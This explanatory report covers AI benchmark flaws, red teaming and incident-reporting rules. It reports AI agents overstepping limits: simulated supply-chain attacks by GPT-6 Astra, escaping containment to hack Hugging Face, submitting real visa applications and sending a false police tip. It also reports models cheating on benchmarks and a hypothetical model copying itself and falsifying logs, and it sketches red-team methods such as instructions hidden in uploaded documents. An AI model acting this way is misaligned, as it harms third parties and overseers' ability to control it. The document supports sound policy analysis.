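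Bad checks lower a model's score and memorised answers raise it, so a reader who sees only the total cannot tell how much each has affected it. OpenAI has an interest in how people rank its models, but it published examples that anyone can compare with the projects' public code. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, now labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Its paper *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An outside audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15% to 24% of them unsolvable.

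If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model can reach 80% only by passing some of the broken ones. Some checks were loose enough to accept incomplete fixes. Some models also cheated by copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark for that reason, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability.

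### Picking the best of several results

Visitors to Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, type whatever they like, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Software turns the votes into a score for each model, adjusted for the strength of its opponents.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies privately tested several unreleased versions of a model and published a score for only one. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4 in 2025.

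Suppose a company has five equally good versions of a model, and each would score 1,200 if enough people voted. With a limited number of votes, they might by chance score 1,185, 1,192, 1,200, 1,208 and 1,215. The company releases the highest-scoring one, and the leaderboard shows 1,215 for a version no better than the other four.

To see how much luck matters, the researchers entered two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. On Arena's scale, a 17-point lead means winning about 52% of the votes, so a company can climb several places with a barely noticeable advantage.

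LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said the gap between the two copies was ordinary noise because their margins of error overlapped. That is correct, but a company that can keep its highest score benefits from noise. LMArena's argument about the size of the effect is stronger. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in after release. Singh and colleagues had simulated a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions, but that figure depends on how much they assumed the versions differed. When versions do differ, choosing the best one also gives users a better model. Several members of Singh's team work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

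Arena's rules as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allow private tests of several versions. Arena labels the released model's score "preliminary" until enough new votes have arrived. Readers who wait for those votes should avoid most of the bias, but the rules do not require a company to publish how many versions it tried.

### Right once or right every time

A business that uses a model to read invoices needs it to be right every time, but most benchmarks report how often a model is right on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured both. The researchers, who work at Google, wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture aren't steaming. The questions come in groups of four versions of the same task, and each of 18 models answered every question six times.

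The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, which takes 16 right answers. On that measure, the same five models averaged 86%.

A single mistake can lower a score sharply under this rule. Suppose a model answers each of the four questions in a group six times and gets one answer wrong, so that 23 of its 24 answers, or 96%, are right. There are 15 ways to pick four of the six answers to the question it once got wrong, and only five of them leave out the wrong answer, so the model scores 33% for the group.

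If a model got a random 3% of its answers wrong, it would get 16 in a row right only about 61% of the time. The top models did better because their mistakes were concentrated on certain questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the lost marks came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right. A user could learn to avoid tasks that a model always fails, but would find it harder to plan for occasional failures.

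Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development, so the 86% is not an estimate of how reliable these models are on easy questions in general. Individual people answered 91% of the original questions in the final set correctly. No one answered the same question twice, so there is no human figure for consistency. The researchers have published about a fifth of the questions and kept the rest private, which makes it harder for later models to learn the answers in training.

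### How red teaming works

A benchmark gives every model the same tasks, while red teamers change their approach as they learn what works. Red teamers may be a company's own staff, hired specialists, government testers or volunteers, and they increasingly use AI models for some of the searching. As with audits, what they can look for depends on the access they get.

Suppose a bank wants to know whether its chatbot will reveal one customer's balance to another. The bank and the testers agree on what counts as a failure, which version to test and whether its safety filters stay on. A tester might begin by asking for the balance, then pretend to be the customer's husband, hide an instruction in an uploaded document or spread the request over several messages. If the chatbot gives a figure, somebody has to check whether it is real or invented. The testers repeat the attack to see how often it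 works, and try again after the bank has changed the chatbot.

The public usually gets a summary with a count of successful attacks and a few examples. Testers often hold back the exact wording of a dangerous attack so that others cannot copy it, which also prevents outsiders from repeating the test.

One of the largest public exercises took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. More than 2,200 people had 50 minutes each to try to make models from eight companies break their rules, for example by revealing a hidden credit card number. Participants succeeded in about 15% of some 17,000 conversations. The organisers set the challenges and the participants were trying to cause failures, so the figure doesn't measure how often the models failed in ordinary use. A crowd of this size is more useful for finding kinds of failure that a small team might miss.

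AISI ran a more specialised test on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. In several earlier incidents, AI systems taking cybersecurity tests had attacked real targets outside the test. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how AISI tested whether Astra would do the same. A supply-chain attack reaches people by tampering with software they rely on.

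The testers told Astra to complete a cybersecurity test. Other AI models simulated everything it dealt with, so nothing it did could reach a real computer. AISI also switched off the filters that normally block this kind of activity, to see what the model would attempt without them. Astra created fake identities and put malicious code into simulated software projects, although nobody had authorised it to attack them.

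*GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) puts the rate in its headline. AISI designed the scenarios to find out whether this behaviour would occur, and most people do not use Astra for hacking tests with its filters off. A hurried reader could miss this and conclude that Astra attacks somebody in three out of ten jobs. It is more informative that Astra attacked more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, which suggests that the tendency has grown. Models may, however, behave differently when they recognise a test.

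### What it means to find nothing

When testers document a failure, they prove that it can happen under the conditions of the test, but they prove much less when they find no failure, even if the test is large.

The audit example of 3,000 random questions with no dangerous answers used a shortcut called the rule of three. After a number of random trials with no failures, the highest plausible failure rate is about three divided by that number. That is one in 1,000 after 3,000 trials, 1% after 300 and 10% after 30. In the audit example, a chatbot that answers one question in 1,000 dangerously has a 0.999 chance of answering any one question safely, so its chance of answering all 3,000 safely is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. A chatbot with a higher failure rate would probably have given at least one dangerous answer.

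An attack that works one time in 1,000 can still be a risk, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has that chance of success, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The rule works only for random trials, and red teamers do not pick their attempts at random. A team might make 3,000 attempts that are all variations on ten ideas and never try an eleventh that would work every time. A long search by skilled people is still better evidence than a short one by beginners, but nobody can use it to calculate a failure rate for attacks the team did not think of.

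A score of zero on one hacking test can mislead people about what a model can do. In September 2026, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reported that the model had solved none of the firm's "Elite" challenges, the top level in a test of attacks on real software and hardware. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that the same model had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The tests were different, so both results can be right. But anyone who had concluded from Irregular's result that Astra could not break into a well-secured network would have had to reconsider.

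A perfect score also proves less when there are few runs. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs, but a model that succeeded only 78% of the time would have about a one-in-20 chance of doing the same.

### Reading a published score

Reporters have to fit such results into a headline. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, used the time of the fastest of 12 runs. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) answers "Yes, in a test setting". Its opening paragraph explains that AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

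Small differences between models' scores can also mislead readers. Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 had scored 71.4% on AISI's hardest set of individual hacking tasks, "higher" than the 68.6% scored by Anthropic's Claude Mythos. If each score came from 100 independent attempts, each would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and the models' order could easily be due to chance.

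Models probably improved a good deal at programming as their scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23% to 80%. But because of the broken tasks, a legislator can't tell from those scores alone how much they improved, or conclude that they became more than three times as good.

A benchmark score summarizes many answers, so it is hard for a judge to use in a lawsuit about one answer. If a hospital's chatbot scored 97% on a medical benchmark, the chance that it advised a particular patient correctly could be higher or lower, because the patient's question may have been unlike those in the benchmark, or the hospital may have used a different version of the model. A log of the conversation would be better evidence of what the chatbot told the patient.

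Many of these mistakes are avoidable if whoever publishes a score prints a few facts beside it.

| What to print | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The model version and which safeguards were on | AISI tested Astra without the cyber safeguards that public users face |
| How many tasks and attempts there were, with the margin of error | A lead of three points may be luck |
| Whether the score is for one try, the best of several or every try | The top models' average on Humanity's First Exam fell to 86% when every answer had to be right |
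| The tools, time and computing power the model had | AISI found that raising the limit on computing changed how capable models appeared |
| Any change in the test since earlier scores | Epoch AI upgraded the software it uses to run SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 |
| How people or older models did on the same test | GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into the network that both Astra models did |
| Who ran the test, and whether they withheld other results | A company may have tried many versions and published the best |
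| Known faults, and whether the model could have seen the answers | Models had memorised parts of SWE-bench Verified |

A short news item has room for the most important details. It could report that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts, and that a model from earlier in the year had failed every time. It could add that Astra's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and Astra had some accidental help.

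## Which AI incidents must be reported, to whom and how fast?

AISI published the results of tests in which GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated projects. But when an AI system does something harmful outside a test, the company running it may be the only one that knows. Incident-reporting laws require companies to tell others, usually a public authority and sometimes the people affected or investors.

An AI incident, in the ordinary sense, is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm, or breaks the limits set for it. Each law has its own narrower definition. No US federal law requires AI developers in general to report dangerous behaviour, according to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). Existing reporting duties come from the EU, a few US states and older rules that apply to most companies.

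| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Penalty | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days after the provider learns of it; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | National market surveillance authority | Set by national law | No routine publication |
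| EU AI Act, Article 55 (most powerful general-purpose models) | A "serious incident", defined as above | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | No routine publication |
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", which usually involves death or injury | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police | Up to $1 million per violation | Anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
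| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Essentially the same as California's | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million for a first violation | Yearly reports from that office |
| US rules for public companies | A cybersecurity incident that the company judges material to investors | Four business days after that judgement | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | SEC enforcement | The company's filing |
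| Data breach laws in all 50 states | Exposure of certain personal information | Varies | The people affected, and sometimes regulators | Varies | Some states publish the notices |

### How much harm it takes

SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. They must report harm from a catastrophic risk, which National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) describes as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. They must also report losing control of a model, or having its weights stolen or tampered with, if someone dies or is injured as a result. Deception is the only event they must report even if it causes no harm. It is reportable when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases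 the risk of catastrophe.

If a model copies itself to an outside server and falsifies its logs so that staff won't notice, the developer might have to report it. The law requires no report if the model makes the copy openly and staff delete it, because nobody was hurt or deceived.

New York's law and a similar one in Illinois, SB 315, shorten the deadline to 72 hours but keep essentially the same definition of a reportable incident, so the shorter deadline makes no difference to events outside that definition. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concluded at the end of November that no case of an AI agent breaking out of its limits had clearly met the definition. California officials took that view of the July breach at Hugging Face.

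The EU's definition covers more everyday harm. Article 73 could require a report about a hiring program that unlawfully screened out women, even though nobody was injured. But that duty applies to high-risk systems, and in practice it will start with the other high-risk rules, which the EU has postponed until December 2027 or later.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act already applies to the most powerful general-purpose models. It is less clear whether "serious incident" covers an agent that hacks a company without causing injury or serious damage. Fischer and Presta note that European Commission guidelines include cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines are not binding. A voluntary EU code of practice sets deadlines for the Act's requirement to report "without undue delay", including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

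The older American rules protect people whose data leaked and investors who might lose money. If an agent exposed a hospital's patient records, state law would probably require the hospital to notify the patients. If the agent sent a false report to the police, neither the data breach laws nor the SEC rule would normally apply. The SEC rule also covers only public companies. Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026, and the listing would bring it under the rule.

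### Three clocks in Anthropic's disclosures

That October, Anthropic disclosed several things its models had done during testing without being told to. One model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

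An AI model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) uses the dates in this case to show that "how fast" can refer to several delays.

| Clock | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|
| Occurrence: when the model acted | July |
| Detection: when Anthropic found out | Late September |
| Disclosure: when Anthropic told the police | Early October |

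The police criticised a delay of roughly two months, nearly all of which passed before Anthropic detected the incident. California's 15-day deadline runs from discovery, so Anthropic would probably have met it if the law had covered the tip. Better monitoring might have shortened the delay by about two months, but a shorter reporting deadline could have shortened it by a few days at most.

At other companies, the longer delay came after detection. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test by an outside lab, and only did so when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. A reporting deadline would have helped in both cases.

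OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its own investigation. Early findings can be wrong, but SB 53 lets a developer amend its report as it learns more.

A public company must report an incident to the SEC within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. It may have known about the incident for some time before deciding, but SEC rules require it to make that decision without unreasonable delay.

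Anthropic's disclosures also show that what the public learns about an incident can depend on sources other than the company. Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October and published a report the next day that confirmed several incidents but did not name the affected systems. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) attributes the numbers and dates of the visa applications to a State Department official.

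### What California keeps confidential

Developers and members of the public can file SB 53 reports through a confidential portal, which California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) describes on its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The form must have fields for the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short plain description and whether it involved a company's internal use of a model. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

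SB 53 exempts developers' reports from California's public records law, which otherwise lets anyone request documents held by public bodies. Journalists and people affected by an incident therefore can't use that law to get the report. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may share reports with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after considering trade secrets and security.

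From January 2027, Cal OES must publish a yearly summary that combines the incidents and removes names. It must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Few companies train models this large, so readers could identify the developer from a detailed account of an incident. Publishing only totals would avoid that problem, but readers would learn little about what went wrong.

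The first summary may also be short if Fischer and Presta are right that few events meet the definition. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California still has to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They include how reports are sorted among the early choices that will shape how well SB 53 works.

### The federal guidance of October 2026

A week after Anthropic's disclosures, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance with a much broader definition. The guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), uses the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence", but mainly concerns agents that companies train or test on long tasks with little supervision.

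A control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that compromise the operator's limits on the task or the operator's means of human oversight. It counts whether it happens in development, testing or use, even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

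An action doesn't count as uninstructed if an attacker directed it. The guidance also separates control incidents, which come from an AI system, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, which target a system or its data. One event can be both, such as when an agent breaks into another company's network.

| Event | Federal guidance | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A model submits visa applications to a real website during a test | Probably a control incident | No report without injury or qualifying deception |
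| The same model tries to, but a network filter blocks it | Probably a near miss | No report |
| An agent pays a fraudster because of hidden text in an invoice | Not a control incident, because the fraudster gave the instruction | No report |
| A thief copies a developer's model weights | Cybersecurity incident | Report only if death or injury results |

Companies have to decide for themselves whether an action was "significant". The agencies tell them to set criteria and severity scores in advance, but leave a common scoring system for future work.

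The guidance has ten practices, from preparation to reporting. Hoefer explains that under the guidance, companies should preserve records, keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did and analyse the root cause. They should write a report afterwards and strengthen their controls before restarting the agents.

Notification covers three practices that meet different needs: coordinating with the people affected, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The Philadelphia police needed to hear quickly that a homicide tip was false, and a confidential report to the federal government would not have told them. Other developers need to know which safeguard failed, but not necessarily which police department received the tip. The agencies also offer channels for reporting near misses, and ask developers to open their own channel for incident reports from outsiders.

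It isn't always clear who should report an incident. When Gemini hacked the three companies, an outside laboratory was running the test of Google's model. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people, lists clearer responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

Some companies may also wonder where their reports will go. NIST's part of the guidance came from its Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the Commerce Department. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

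The October guidance could acquire legal force under California's SB 53 if Cal OES designates it. Cal OES can designate a federal law or guidance document only if its reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer that then chose to follow the federal document would break California law if it failed to comply with it.

### What followed the White House demand

On 9 October, the White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and fix the harm. Aydogan, citing a report by Axios, says the task force called this a national security obligation but specified no penalties or means of enforcement.

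The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders had warned companies that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated. They put Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, in charge of building a system to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and other problems. New laws and rules were not discussed at the meeting. The task force has until about 12 February 2027 to decide how the government should handle the technology.

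By November the emphasis had moved towards reassuring operators of critical infrastructure. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) describes a meeting on 12 November about encouraging them to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Michael also discussed standards for how developers report safety incidents. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) stresses that the meeting produced no rule or new legal protection.

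Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* goes further, saying the task force advised agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months. But Emergent, a software company, dates the meeting both to a Thursday and to 14 November, which was a Saturday. Even if the account is right, advice to agencies would not stop private lawsuits.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from liability when they share certain information about cyber threats, expires on 11 December 2026. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* that 35 industry groups have asked Congress to extend the protection. The law would protect a company that shared the technical signs of an attack, but probably not one that disclosed that its model had filed visa applications.

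At a House committee hearing on 2 December, while Congress was still arguing over whether to legislate, Morgan Plummer of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation called for mandatory reporting of serious incidents to federal regulators. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) also describes an outline by two Democrats and a Republican for a SAFE AI Act, which would require developers to publish and enforce safety frameworks, with civil penalties for violations.

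Representative Eric Burlison, a Republican, asked where existing laws fell short and warned that a rule might take two or three years to write and be out of date when it took effect. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another nonprofit, argued that people had designed the test environments and supervised the agents, so the law could hold them to a standard of reasonable care. Both objections have some force, but a court can apply that standard only after someone learns of the incident. Merken and Scarcella point out that a company may have no clear duty to disclose alarming behaviour in a test if no data leaked and no investors or consumers were harmed.

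### GovAI's seven recommendations

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, reports that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government testers, companies that AI agents had broken into and AI firms' own announcements, although several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. The brief recommends seven changes, each with a drawback.

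| Recommendation | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | There may be far too many to read |
| Cover incidents in training, testing and internal use | Reports would describe products that rivals don't know about |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | Few outsiders have the skills, and they would need confidential data |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to whoever runs it | Tracing could also expose lawful users |
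| Specify which data developers must preserve | Logs contain other people's private information |
| Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports | Careless companies might escape consequences |
| Make developers plan fixes, check that they carry them out and share the lessons | A detailed lesson might help attackers |

Tracing AI agents to their developers seems especially useful, because it would let outsiders alert a developer to an incident and so start any reporting deadline that runs from detection. The Philadelphia police, for example, could hardly complain to Anthropic about a tip if they didn't know an Anthropic model had sent it.

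Near misses can reveal a weak safeguard before anyone gets hurt. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes them in its working definition of an incident and uses nine case studies from safety-critical industries to compare mandatory thresholds with voluntary channels.

The volume of near-miss reports could be a problem, though. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 agent tasks a day and its filters block a forbidden action in one of every 1,000. That makes 100 blocked actions a day, or 1,500 in California's 15-day reporting period. A regulator could ask for individual reports on the most serious and monthly totals for the rest. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May workshop, distinguishes formal reports to an authority from a continuous exchange of safety information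 among companies, researchers and governments. Many near misses would be better suited to the exchange.

### Should a company that reports be safe from punishment?

A useful incident report explains what failed, when the company noticed and what its engineers knew. Hoefer observes that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. A company that expects its report to be used in court may write as little as it can.

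A company may decide not to report an incident. Suppose reporting a secret incident would cost the company $10 million in lawsuits and lost sales. If it stays silent, there is a 20% chance that the incident comes out anyway and costs $20 million, so silence costs $4 million on average. A $1 million fine for failing to report would raise that average to only $4.2 million. To make reporting cheaper than silence, lawmakers would have to protect the company from most of the $10 million, impose a far larger fine, or raise the chance of discovery to nearly 50%.

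Aviation offers a model for protecting people who report incidents. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes identifying details. If the violation was unintentional and the pilot reported it within ten days, the regulator generally waives any fine or suspension. Airlines and regulators therefore get candid reports of small errors. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and a separate agency investigates accidents and publishes its findings.

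The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, credits much of aviation's safety record to studying past accidents and incidents, but cautions that AI differs in important respects. One important difference for safe harbours is that NASA's system mainly protects individuals, whose employers and air traffic controllers often have their own records of the same flight. A safe harbour for AI incidents would protect the organisation that developed the agent and chose its safeguards, and that organisation may hold the only record of what the agent did.

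*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes shielding developers from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. For a voluntary scheme, it suggests that developers pay a deposit and get it back in stages as they participate in good faith. The deposit would give a company a reason to keep reporting, but somebody would still need to check whether it had left anything out.

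A safe harbour law could stop a regulator from using a company's report against it, while still letting a court order the company to hand over the underlying logs. The law could also deny protection to a company that reports late, conceals part of what happened or repeats a failure it had promised to fix. Engineers could then report near misses frankly, and injured people could still get the evidence they need for a lawsuit.

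Publicity warns people who might be affected, lets outside researchers check the company's explanation and puts pressure on a slow regulator. But it can also punish companies that monitor their agents closely, because they will find more incidents than companies that hardly look. That is a good reason to keep routine near misses confidential at first, but a much weaker reason to delay telling the Philadelphia police or to hide an incident that has already harmed someone outside the company.

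## What can be concluded from counts of AI incidents?

Most reports that companies file under incident laws stay confidential, so people who want to know how often AI causes harm usually turn to public collections. Three of the best known rely mainly on news coverage: the AI Incident Database, a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository.

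| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Mostly news, plus court filings, official notices and company statements | News articles | Mostly news |
| What gets in | A specific event in which AI played an important part in alleged harm or near harm | Events in which AI led to harm (incidents) or plausibly could (hazards) | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation |
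| Who classifies | Human editors | AI models | Its editors and volunteers |
| Total | Incident numbers up to 1618 at the end of July 2026 | About 19,565 on 2 December 2026 | More than 850 in 2022 |

### What gets into each collection

Editors at the AI Incident Database ask whether a harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system when they decide whether to count it. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) also explains when a near harm counts. For example, it counts when a bank employee stops a customer from paying a scammer who has cloned a relative's voice, because someone outside the system prevented the loss. A robot detecting its own fault and shutting down usually doesn't count. The editors record allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

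The OECD uses software to decide which news events count as AI incidents. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a company called Event Registry processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. One OpenAI model discards groups that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or neither. The models then label each article separately, and the group gets the most common label.

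Hazards make up a good part of the total in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, so the total is not the number of times AI has hurt someone. When the total stood at 19,565, six of the nine entries listed for 2 December were hazards. One hazard was Elon Musk warning in interviews that AI could end humanity, which the AI Incident Database would normally exclude as speculation.

AIAAIC is broad in a different way, because it includes controversies and automated systems that some people would not call AI. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024), co-written by AIAAIC's Charlie Pownall, argues that existing ways of sorting harms can be narrow and unclear and often overlook what the wider public needs. The team tested its own categories by asking a crowd of annotators to apply them.

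### One break-in, at least eight entries

The total number of incidents depends heavily on where one event ends and the next begins. The AI Incident Database, for example, records the July break-in at Hugging Face as a single entry, *Incident 1604*, with 12 reports attached. Under its rules, a later article, lawsuit or official response about the same event belongs in the existing entry.

The OECD monitor has at least eight entries on the Hugging Face break-in, dated from 21 July to 23 August. Some add later news, but several describe the same attack and give conflicting details. *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) dates it to 11–13 July, while *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) gives 22 July. The first entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), mentions only one victim. An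 entry from a week later, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), lists four more.

Some of the repetition comes from the monitor's method, which adds articles to an event for four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. A model is supposed to merge similar entries, but it evidently missed some here. The OECD's description gives no error rate for the models' labels or for the merging, so a researcher who needs a reliable count would have to check a sample by hand.

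Human editors also have to decide what counts as a single incident. The AI Incident Database has one entry for fake airport videos of voters supporting the Kosovo politician Albin Kurti and another for fake airport videos of voters opposing him. Scammers faking a picture of a missing puppy and Discord's software wrongly banning more than 8,000 users each count as one incident.

### Why a count goes up

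The AI Incident Database added 108 entries between November 2025 and January 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*) and 109 in the next three months. It then added 148 between May and July, a rise of 36%. After seeing reports of faked videos around Kosovo's election, Atherton went back through the local press for older cases. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, and without those 15 the rise would have been 22%. Other entries describe events from as far back as 2020. In the *AI Incident Roundup* for May to July, Atherton (2026) warns against reading clusters like the Kosovo entries as a measure of how often harm occurred.

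The incident count for a year can vary even after the year has ended. The security firm RockCyber reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index gives 362 incidents in the database for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. TechRound, citing an analysis by Cybernews, gives 346 for 2025. The 2025 figures may differ because they were counted on different dates. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* notes that the database keeps revising past years. RockCyber also cites an analysis that attributed a dip in the 2022 count to a limit on collection rather than a real fall in incidents.

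The number of entries in a collection of AI incidents is roughly the number of times people use AI, multiplied by the chance of harm per use, the share of harms the press reports and the number of entries per reported event. Suppose people use chatbots a billion times in one year and one use in a million causes harm. That makes 1,000 harms, and if the press reports 1% of them, the collection gets 10 entries. The next year, use doubles, the chance of harm halves and the press reports 3%. There are still 1,000 harms, but the collection gets 30 entries, three times as many as the year before, even though each use is half as risky.

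Separating these causes takes data that a list of news stories does not contain:

| What may have changed | What would show it |
|---|---|
| People use AI more | Numbers of conversations, tasks or miles |
| Each use is more likely to cause harm | A random sample of uses, checked for harm |
| People notice more of the harm | How many known failures users or monitoring software detect |
| Reporters are more interested | The share of cases in court or complaint files that also made the news |
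| The collection works differently | Dates of events, and a record of what editors searched for |

The OECD notes that AI incidents seem to get more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share reflects what journalists write about, not how risky the systems are. The same limit applies to the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), which sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes and tracks which ones gain or lose coverage relative to the others.

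### What the press misses

Atherton and McGregor expect the database to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting, and to miss more of the harm that affects marginalised groups, happens inside private organisations or looks like ordinary administration. Of the 148 entries from May to July, 27 concern scams and eight concern public power, civil rights or automated decisions by institutions. People who lose money to a faked video usually find out, while those refused a benefit may never learn that a program was involved.

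Researchers can estimate how many incidents went unrecorded by comparing two lists. Suppose newspapers reported 100 wrongful account closures and a regulator received 80 complaints, with 20 cases on both lists. The newspapers reported a quarter of the regulator's cases. If they also reported a quarter of all cases, there were about 400. This works only if being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. Comparing the AI Incident Database with the OECD monitor would give too low a figure, because both depend on the news and tend to miss the same cases.

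### Crashes that companies must report

American regulators can learn about crashes involving automated driving from company reports instead of relying on the press. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued its Standing General Order, which requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes on public roads. The order covers both driverless cars and driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person supervises. A crash can be reportable if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

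NHTSA amended its crash-reporting order in April 2025, and the changes took effect in June. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. They no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because a car needed towing. They must report a minor crash involving a driverless car only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. The number of reports could therefore have fallen after June 2025 even if the cars drove no better.

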